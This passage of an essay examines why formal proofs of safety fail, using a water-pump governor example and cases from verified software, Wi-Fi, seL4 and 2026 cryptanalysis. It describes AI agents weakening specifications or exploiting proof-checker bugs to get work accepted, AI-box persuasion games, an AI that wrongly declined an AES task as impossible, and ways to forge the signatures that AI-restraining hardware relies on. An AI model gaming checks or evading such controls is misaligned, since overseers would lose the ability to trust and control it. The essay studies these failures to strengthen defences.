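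One in a thousand is only an example, though Ord and colleagues give reasons to think it isn't too pessimistic. One statistical model of biomedical publishing implies that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of their papers. Even in hospitals, where a slip can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. A proof checker eliminates most such slips from a proof, but people still choose the assumptions.

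One of their examples is an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. An influential analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and people could only ever observe a world that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held. The formula includes *P*(*X* | not *A*) to account for cases like this, where a flawed argument has a true conclusion.

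When an argument puts a risk at or near zero, almost any correction to the argument raises the estimate. Ord and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it, which is true when the estimate is 50%.

### Four places for a flaw

Ord and colleagues divide an argument's flaws into those in its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, and the model applies it to a particular case. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay warms the rock. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted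 four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A formal proof can also fail because its specification doesn't capture what people needed. In the notation used for the governor, a calculation error means *B* ⊆ *S* is false, so the model allows histories that break the specification. A theory or model error means *W* ⊆ *B* is false, so the real waterworks can do something the model doesn't allow. A specification error means *S* includes histories that harm people.

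Suppose each of the four has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about four in a thousand. A perfect proof checker would remove only the calculation errors and reduce this to about three in a thousand.

Even if the proof is correct, the pump can fail because the model or the specification is wrong. Suppose the pressure gauge jams at 4 bar. The governor allows any rise that would take the reading no higher than 5.8 bar, so it allows a rise of up to 1.8 bar every second. If nobody is drawing water, the real pressure can go from 4 to 7.6 bar in two seconds. Here the model is wrong, because the proof assumed that the gauge is never more than 0.2 bar too low.

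Now suppose the gauge works, but rust has thinned the pipe so that it can bear only five bar. The pressure stays below six bar, as proved, and the pipe bursts at five and a half. The six-bar limit was right when the engineers wrote the specification, but it is too high for the thinned pipe.

Or suppose the pipe is sound, but repeated pressure changes gradually crack it. A controller that swings between three and six bar once a minute puts the pipe through more than half a million cycles a year without breaking the rule, because the engineers limited the wrong quantity. Rechecking the proof would not reveal any of these problems.

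### Bugs at the edges of verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that each came with a machine-checked proof. Each system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when messages are lost. Through testing and code review, the researchers found 16 bugs across the three systems.

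Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi's shim assumed that each client request would arrive in one piece, but networks often deliver a request in several pieces, and this could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but the program used a type of connection that can do both.

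Another three bugs were in the verification tools. One tool would report that a program had passed if the theorem prover crashed while checking it. The last two bugs were in specifications.

The researchers also looked for errors in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent. They found none in more than eight months, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The proofs had evidently worked where they applied. But each of the three systems had at least one flaw in something its guarantees depended on, so one in a thousand would have been a very optimistic value for *P*(not *A*). Fonseca and colleagues caution that three research prototypes are a small sample.

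A larger test in 2026, carried out by an AI system, had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written a data-compression program, lean-zip, and proved in the language Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a researcher gave the program, without its proofs, to a Claude agent, which ran about 106 million tests in about 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. This flaw affected every version of Lean 4. The agent also found that a small malformed file could crash the program through its unverified code for reading archive headers.

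### Two proofs with a gap between them

A system can also fail when each of its parts has a security proof. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges messages with the network, in a step called a handshake, to agree on a secret key, then encrypts its traffic with that key. A 2005 analysis proved that the handshake keeps the key secret. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure as long as a certain counter never repeats a value under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in the slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the handshake had withstood every attack except password guessing for more than a decade.

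"Key Reinstallation Attacks" (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets the counter used for encryption, so counter values repeat and the encryption can fail. The 2005 proof remained true because the key stayed secret, but its model didn't include key installation, so it couldn't guarantee that a device would install the key only once. The encryption proof assumed that counter values wouldn't repeat. The same fault can occur without an attacker if radio noise causes a device to miss a message. Vanhoef discovered the flaw while rereading familiar code and wondering what would happen if one function ran twice.

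Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, attributes the oversight partly to the standard, which was hard for researchers to obtain and didn't formally describe the handshake's states. Green also argues that combining protocols makes the number of cases grow exponentially, beyond what people can check by hand. A commenter disagreed, saying that joining the two proofs wouldn't have been hard and that the standards body could have required it.

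*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) later presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the attack. The model covers the handshake, the encryption, a sleep mode and their interactions, and it supports the claim that the repaired protocol is secure. This shows that the combined analysis was possible, but the researchers knew by then what to look for, and they still had to work from a specification more than three thousand pages long.

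The town should compare what one proof assumes with what another proves. If the governor's proof assumes that the gauge updates every second, someone has to prove or test that it does, and the engineers who supply the gauge may not know that the proof depends on this.

### Hardware that the model left out

The strongest guarantees are supposed to come from the laws of physics. Quantum key distribution lets two parties create a secret key by exchanging single particles of light. Measuring a particle disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces. The security argument therefore doesn't assume that any problem is too hard to compute, and it holds even against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

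*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) describes how researchers defeated two commercial systems without breaking any law of quantum mechanics. The security argument assumed that the receiver's detectors would respond to single particles of light. Under bright light, they behaved as ordinary light sensors instead, and an outsider could control what they registered. The researchers thought that most systems with the same type of detector probably had the same weakness. The security argument depended on an accurate description of a purchased component as well as on physics, which bears on Tegmark's hope for safety that follows from physics.

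Computer processors raise a similar problem for verified software. The seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system, was the first of its kind to have a formal proof of correctness. It also has a proof that programs kept apart by the kernel cannot read each other's secrets. But a processor keeps recently used data in fast memory called a cache, so one program's activity can change how quickly another runs. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the seL4 developers, states that the secrecy proof depends on a hardware model that includes every relevant channel, and acknowledges that theirs does not. The proof covers channels through the kernel's stored data but not those that depend on timing.

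According to CSIRO's *Crisis*, researchers who worked on seL4 warned in September 2017 that operating systems couldn't close these channels until manufacturers specified how their processors behave over time. A few months later, other researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have had access to.

The remedy is hardware with guarantees that a proof can rely on. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel-type and Arm processors tested in earlier work lacked some of the operations needed to clear traces of one program before another runs. A newer experimental processor has these operations and can also wait until a fixed time before it switches programs, much as Lampson proposed masking a channel by adding delays. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 closes the timing channels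 if the hardware works as specified. The town would still have to trust the chip, but engineers could test it against that specification.

### Errors in the checker

In 2026, AI systems helped people find several ways to make Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, accept false statements. Few people expect the checker to be the weak point, because checking a proof is simple compared with finding one. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry first about its assumptions about hardware and code, which remains good advice when the author of the proof is honest.

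The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug made it possible to prove anything, including a contradiction.

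The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, which its maintainer had fixed a week earlier. The disproof exploited both bugs to pass the kernel and an older copy of nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied part of the kernel's design. The Lean team repaired the kernel within an hour of receiving the report.

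A few days before that, the notes for another Lean release had described a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a function outside the kernel that cuts up pieces of text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team uses.

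These cases cast little doubt on ordinary proofs, because someone had to construct each false proof in an unusual way, and an honest author would be very unlikely to run into the same bugs by chance. But an AI system whose training rewards it for getting proofs accepted has a reason to find such bugs, and a checker's bugs then matter as much as the surges missing from the waterworks model.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw would pass a recommended check and then deceive experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because this kind of training keeps producing systems that cheat. Thomas, who bet against it, also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks such tricks are brittle and that Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. Kumar's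 disproof partly supports Thomas, since reviewers who examined it could find the trick. But it was a public demonstration, and a system trying to avoid detection would hide the trick better.

### The specification gap

As AI systems take over the writing of proofs, more of the risk moves to the statements they prove. One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in IronFleet. Its program carried out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered two copies, but its specification didn't require this. When the researchers changed seven lines to remove the protection, the program still passed verification. If a town used the altered program to order doses of chlorine, a repeated message could double the dose.

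IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because most people who build on such a system expect the property. Both sides can be right about the mathematics, but a user who assumed the proof covered the property would still be unprotected.

Sometimes a published standard shows what the specification should have required. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified. Proof couldn't reveal two defects in the software, an error in how one encryption program encoded data and a mix-up in how another derived its keys. In such cases, the code can match the agent's specification while the specification departs from the standard. Standard test data, trials with other companies' software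 and human review caught what the proofs missed. The paper also warns that an agent under pressure to pass a check will weaken the property being checked if that is easier than improving the code.

The standards behind a specification can also be wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper about AI agents that build verified checkers, reports that reviewers found defects in both the agents' specifications and the published standards they were based on.

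A specification that demands too little is more dangerous than one that demands too much. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, found that even carefully prepared specifications can be impossible to satisfy or contradict each other. These errors tend to surface when an agent tries to write the proof and can't. A specification that leaves something out makes the proof easier, so nothing reveals the omission. One defence is to damage the program deliberately and check whether verification still succeeds, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. They built a tool that makes such changes automatically, but for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find the damage that the specification had missed.

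Engineers have no standard against which to check a specification of the broadest requirement, that the system should do no harm. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept from the outside world, such as "harm", must be incomplete.

Suppose the town describes each possible situation by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tank is full and whether the hospital has water. Recording whether each of the roughly one billion combinations is harmful would take 134 megabytes, so a specification of a page or two must rely on general rules. Because harm follows patterns, good rules may classify most cases correctly. But two situations can agree on all 30 facts and still differ in harm, for example if a household in only one of them has a dialysis machine that needs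 running water. The list could be extended to include the machine, but it would still omit other facts that affect harm.

This argument affects proposals to prove that an AI system's plans are safe for people in general, but not claims about a single measurable quantity, such as "the pressure never exceeds six bar". Young's response is to develop physical limits that hold regardless of what the software does.

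### Fewer things to trust

A proof is still useful because it spares the town from having to trust every line of the governor's code. The town can instead inspect a short list of assumptions, including those about the gauge, the pipe and the chip.

The seL4 developers publish a list of the assumptions behind their proof. For one processor family, they assume that about 340 lines of low-level code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware all work correctly. They regard the list as an advantage, because without it a reviewer would have to examine many thousands of lines. A further proof can shorten the list. The collection in *The Prover Is the Judge* depends on an unverified compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. On some processors, the seL4 team avoids relying on the compiler by checking the machine instructions against the verified code.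 But the developers say that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a hardware fault can invalidate any proof about the software.

A short list also shows where to test. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, the components that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers built tests for these components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The town can test its own assumptions too. A second gauge would reveal a jammed one, and an alarm could sound if a reading stays exactly the same for a minute while the motor is running. An inspector could measure the pipe's thickness every year.

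### Barriers that fail together

The other defence is to add barriers that rely on different arguments, so that an error in one doesn't invalidate the others. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If that was wrong, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars would still rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

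Suppose the town has two barriers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that would let a burst happen. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both barriers have one is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of these flaws come from causes that affect both barriers at once. Each barrier then has a 0.0001 chance of a shared flaw and about a 0.0009 chance of a flaw of its own. The chance that both fail is about

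0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001008,

or roughly one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the figure for independent barriers, and the shared causes account for almost all of it. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. Halving the number of shared flaws would nearly halve the risk.

Multiplying the chances that each barrier has a flaw is valid even against an adversary, because no amount of searching will find a flaw that doesn't exist. But an adversary doesn't choose commands or proofs at random, so it isn't valid to multiply the chances that a random one would hit a flaw. Large programs almost always contain some bugs, and two buggy checkers offer limited protection against someone who can search for a single proof that gets past both, as Kumar's disproof did. The second checker did make the task harder, since the disproof needed two separate bugs and failed against an up-to-date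 copy of nanoda.

Using AI systems to build the barriers could make shared flaws more common. *The Prover Is the Judge* suggests having independent agents write several versions of a program from the same standard, an old method that used to cost too much. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, disagreements between the two checkers for each format exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But almost all the agents used the same model, and the paper acknowledges that they can't be assumed to err independently. If every agent misreads a sentence of the standard in the same way, all the versions will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

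Barriers of different kinds are less likely to share a flaw. The sandbox that Moon and Varshney recommend works at a lower level of the computer than their verified framework. It has its own weaknesses, and they cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly ten years. They also compare their approach to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever the cause.

The town could fit such a valve to the main, with a spring that opens it at six bar. It needs no gauge, software or electricity, so it would still work if the gauge jammed and the governor let the pressure rise. It would not help with the rusted pipe that bursts at five and a half bar, or with a pipe that cracks from repeated swings below six. And if the engineers set both the governor and the valve using a pipe rating from the AI system's report, one wrong digit in that rating would defeat both. To guard against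 that, they could raise the pressure in the pipe to the governor's limit before connecting any homes, and see whether it holds.

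## Actions proved impossible, assumed too hard, or not yet achieved

People who call an action impossible may have a proof from stated axioms, or they may only mean they see no way to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew this distinction in 2008 in essays about problems dismissed as impossible.

Yudkowsky had already tested an action that people assumed, but had not proved, to be impossible. In 2002 he played the boxed AI in the first two informal experiments on whether people would let one out. Both guards were sure that no argument would persuade them, and both opened the box. He won only one of three later games, so persuasion doesn't always work, but the first two guards' certainty was poor evidence that they would keep the box closed.

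The town's engineers might call four things impossible. They have proved that no sequence of commands raises the pressure above six bar in their model. Lifting three million litres of water by 50 metres with less than about 410 kilowatt-hours would contradict accepted physics. They believe that forging the water board's signature on an order to raise the six-bar limit would take more computing power than anyone has. And nobody has picked the lock on the pump house. Overturning the claim about energy would take a revolution in physics, but a faster method of calculation would be enough to forge the signature, and a better locksmith might be able to pick the lock.

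### A cipher that no computer can break

Some security claims don't depend on any calculation being hard. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a secret key made of random bits, as long as the message. The sender flips only the message bits where the key has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the encrypted bits 101. If the key was 000, the message was 101, and if the key was 111, the message was 010. Each of the eight possible messages goes with exactly one of the eight keys, and all the keys are equally likely. So for any message *m* and intercepted text *c*,

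*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*).

Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that an eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad knows no more about its contents than before. A computer of unlimited power could try every key, but it would only produce a list of every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent.

The proof that a one-time pad keeps messages secret requires a key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. In the 1940s Soviet agencies used some of their pads twice. Combining two encrypted messages that share a key cancels the key out, and American codebreakers later read parts of about 3,000 messages. The proof also covers only secrecy. If a town encrypts its pump commands with a one-time pad, an intruder who flips a bit in transit can turn one command into another without being able to read either.

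Shared random numbers can also prevent that. Suppose the water board and the governor share a list with three random 64-bit codes for every second, one for each command, and the governor accepts only the codes for the current second. An intruder's guess has a three in 2⁶⁴ chance of being accepted, or about one in six billion billion, however much computing the intruder has. The list needs 24 bytes for each second, so thirty years of codes would take about 23 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

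### Why most digital locks depend on hard problems

The town could therefore have a link to its pump that no advance in computing would break. But most schemes for restraining AI need more than a link between two parties who trust each other. With shared codes, anyone who reads the governor's copy of the list can give the governor orders. An authority that licensed millions of AI chips this way would have to deliver a secret list to each chip and guard a copy of every list. An inspector from another country couldn't check a chip's report without holding codes that would also let the inspector forge one.

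Public-key cryptography avoids these problems. In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not, in practice, to make one. In public-key encryption, the public key encrypts messages and the private key decrypts them. The best-known scheme, RSA, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but seem to be very hard to recover from their product.

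No signature scheme of this kind can be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The checking procedure is public and a signature has a limited length, so the attacker can try every string of that length until one passes. A signature in HAWK, a scheme proposed in 2023, can be 555 bytes (4,440 bits) long. Trying up to 2⁴⁴⁴⁰ strings is hopeless, but a cleverer method might need far fewer steps. The belief that no such method exists is called a hardness assumption.

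Cryptographers' security proofs are usually conditional. They show that nobody can break a scheme if a certain mathematical problem takes too much computing to solve. The proofs themselves can also be wrong. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes an error that AI systems found in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme.

In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why public-key schemes are especially exposed. They need a calculation that is fast in one direction and slow in the other, with a hidden shortcut for whoever holds the private key. People have found only a handful of mathematical structures that seem to allow this, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Ciphers in which both sides share a key can use messier designs, which are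 harder to untangle.

Much of the "provable" hardware for restraining AI depends on these assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would check signatures before allowing an action, and the chips in Aguirre's scheme would sign reports of their work and stop without a licence from the authority. For the town's pump, engineers can prove that the six-bar limit changes only when two valid signatures arrive. If an AI system forges both, the limit changes even though the theorem is still true. A chip that checks a mathematical proof itself needs no hardness assumption for that check, but it needs one if it relies on another machine's signed statement that the proof passed. The chip's resistance to tampering, like the pump-house lock's, depends on nobody having found a way in.

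### Hardness assumptions under attack in 2026

HAWK is a cryptographic scheme designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Experts had estimated that an attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ operations to recover the private key of its smallest version, which is a test version. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with the AI system Claude Mythos Preview, that needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. At a billion operations a second, 2⁶⁴ operations would take 585 years and 2³⁸ would take less than five minutes. The real operations are slower, but the attack did run, and Green puts its running time at a few hours.

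The larger versions, meant for real use, remain impractical to attack, but the attack also roughly halves their security exponent. Doubling the key size would restore that security. But HAWK's appeal was its small size and speed, and its designers report on their project page, *Hawk*, that such repairs would make it uncompetitive. They withdrew it from the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency, the day after Anthropic published.

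In 2024 researchers broke the problem that HAWK's security first depended on, and the designers changed the definition to exclude that attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) gave reasons for confidence in the new version but warned that a certain further discovery would halve its bits of security. Experts did not make that discovery in two rounds of review over two years. The AI system made it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with a human operator who was not a specialist in the field.

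Green finds it particularly concerning that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Experts had not searched very far, so their failure to break HAWK was weaker evidence of its security than it looked. Such surprises also happen without AI, as when an attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another NIST candidate.

Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher with a shared key. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer. The new attack works on a seven-round version, not the full cipher, and is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier one. By Green's account, it still needs 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Encrypting them at a billion a second would take more than a million billion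 years. Nobody can run the attack, so the speedup is theoretical, and Green calls the result a small increment in knowledge.

The AES work began with a mistake of the kind Yudkowsky described. At first the AI system wouldn't attempt the task because, it said, nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES. Researchers told it to look for new ideas, and it found one within days. The system had claimed that better attacks were impossible when the literature showed only that none had been published.

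An attack can also improve far more abruptly than this. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁸⁶ operations, which had looked like a comfortable margin, but Anthropic reports an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still protected by its eleven additional rounds.

### An assumption that failed without practical effect

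In October 2026 a much more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Suppose the town's waterworks has *n* valves, each open or closed, and a list of rules that each concern three valves, such as "valve 2 is open, or valve 5 is closed, or valve 9 is open". 3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether some setting of the valves satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computer scientists had used it as the premise of many theorems about what computers can't do quickly.

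Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, using an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The proof is formalised in Lean, and an internal Claude system found the core of the result with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time. Cook (2026) briefly explains the question and its answer in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

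Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem of that size, so the town would check its valves no faster than before. Even so, every impossibility result that assumed ETH has lost its support. The HAWK scheme ended even though its assumption was only weakened.

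### The lattice papers

Anthropic published four papers on November 30, 2026 about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum standards, which are encryption and signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, are based on problems about finding particular points in a lattice. Some schemes use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity keeps keys small. One paper describes a quantum attack on structured-lattice problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice-based schemes.

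A panel of cryptographers saw the results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Against the smallest versions of the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, though still far too many to be practical. Anthropic found no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attacks on the unstructured ones.

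An attack can be a theoretical advance and still take more operations than its predecessors, because theory concerns how the number of operations grows as the problem size *n* increases. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) operations and a new one takes 2^(16(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ operations and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. The new attack takes fewer operations only when *n* passes about 4,800, after which its advantage grows without limit. The NIST standards keep the corresponding size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which is not the kind of growth the new attack exploits best.

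Cryptographers agree that the attack is not a danger now, but they draw different lessons from it. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and asks why designers accepted the extra structure when larger keys would have avoided the risk. He adds that people often improve such impractical methods. CIRG also expects improvements but doesn't know whether the attack will ever reach the standards. It still recommends moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

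Both positions are reasonable. Attacking today's keys is no easier than before, but people had trusted these schemes partly because nobody knew how to exploit their structure, and that reason no longer holds.

### The joint statement of December 5

In the year's most serious and least detailed disclosure, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI systems. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. The companies wrote that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They didn't publish their methods or say how much the findings weaken the cryptography.

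Outsiders can therefore judge the findings only by how people who know more have reacted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes immediately. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most older public-key systems. British officials confirmed a discovery but saw no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. But the companies' own plans suggest real concern, because they have moved the migration of their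 systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

"No immediate threat" is less reassuring to someone about to seal a chip into a pump for thirty years. The chip would need a way to switch to a new signature scheme, and it would normally accept only updates with a valid signature under the old one. An attacker who can forge old signatures can also send updates the chip will accept, so the town has to switch before the old scheme fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

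Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that the foundations of digital security are crumbling. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on those foundations and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries, rather than from an absence of attacks. That is the right standard, but it makes confidence depend on who did the scrutinising. HAWK had survived every attempt to break it until a more thorough attacker tried. A hardness assumption used to restrain an AI system has to survive scrutiny by systems at least as good at mathematics as that one.

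### A proved minimum for multiplying matrices

Some limits on computing have been proved. Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows and columns must take at least about *n*² steps, because the answer contains *n*² numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected that an exponent of 2 was attainable.

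The exponent of matrix multiplication is not 2. In October 2026, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) soon explained in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can do better. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a complete independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two different checkers. The researchers who hoped for an exponent of 2 had made the reverse of the AES mistake, since nobody had seen the obstacle to reaching it.

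Training and running neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so a lower limit on its exponent seems like it could bound an AI system. But the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as *n* increases, and it only loosely constrains the number needed at any particular size. For fixed sizes, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

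For two-by-two matrices, the formula guarantees only that multiplying them takes at least three multiplications, but mathematicians have known since 1971 that it takes seven. An older bound of roughly 2.5*n*² is stronger than the new formula until *n* passes about 625. At *n* = 1,000, the new formula raises the guaranteed minimum only from 2.5 million to 2.8 million, while the ordinary method uses a billion. At *n* = 10,000, the theorem still does not rule out a method that uses 2,000 times fewer multiplications than the ordinary one.

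The theorem also concerns exact products of arbitrary matrices. Neural networks tolerate rounding, and their designers can choose matrices that are mostly zeros or replace the multiplication with another operation. An engineer who wanted to prove that the town's AI system couldn't finish a harmful calculation within its 100 kilowatt-hours would need to know the minimum energy that calculation would take by any method, which the matrix theorem doesn't provide.

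### Getting around a sound theorem

A pump at the top of a well can't draw water up more than about ten metres, however good the pump is, because it only removes air from the pipe and atmospheric pressure lifts the water. But a pump at the bottom can push water up hundreds of metres, because the limit applies only to suction.

In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that a theory or device can't do something, and people have gotten around several of them in the same way. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's results. Some physicists suspected that hidden variables, facts missing from the theory, determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables could reproduce the theory's predictions, and for decades many physicists considered the question settled.

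Von Neumann's proof assumed that the average value of a sum of two quantities is always the sum of their averages, even for particles with the same hidden variables. In 1966, John Bell showed that no hidden variables can satisfy this assumption. An electron's spin, measured in suitable units along either of two perpendicular directions, is always +1 or −1. If hidden variables fixed both results, their sum would be −2, 0 or 2. But quantum mechanics treats the sum as a separate quantity, and measuring it gives √2 or −√2, about ±1.41.

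Bell objected that the values for a single particle don't have to add. Measuring the sum takes a separate measurement along a third direction, and its result need not equal the sum of the results that the other two measurements would have given. The averages over many particles do add, which is all that quantum mechanics requires. David Bohm had already published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952, and the philosopher Grete Hermann had criticised von Neumann's assumption in 1935, with little effect. Some historians and philosophers now argue that von Neumann meant to exclude only a narrower class of theories. On that reading, his theorem was sound and others misread what it ruled out.

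The diffraction limit concerns a device rather than a theory. Ernst Abbe calculated in 1873 that a light microscope can't separate details closer together than about

*d* = *λ*/(2*NA*),

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light and a very good lens, *d* is a little under 200 nanometres. Light spreads into a blur of about that size, and two glowing molecules inside one blur look like a single spot.

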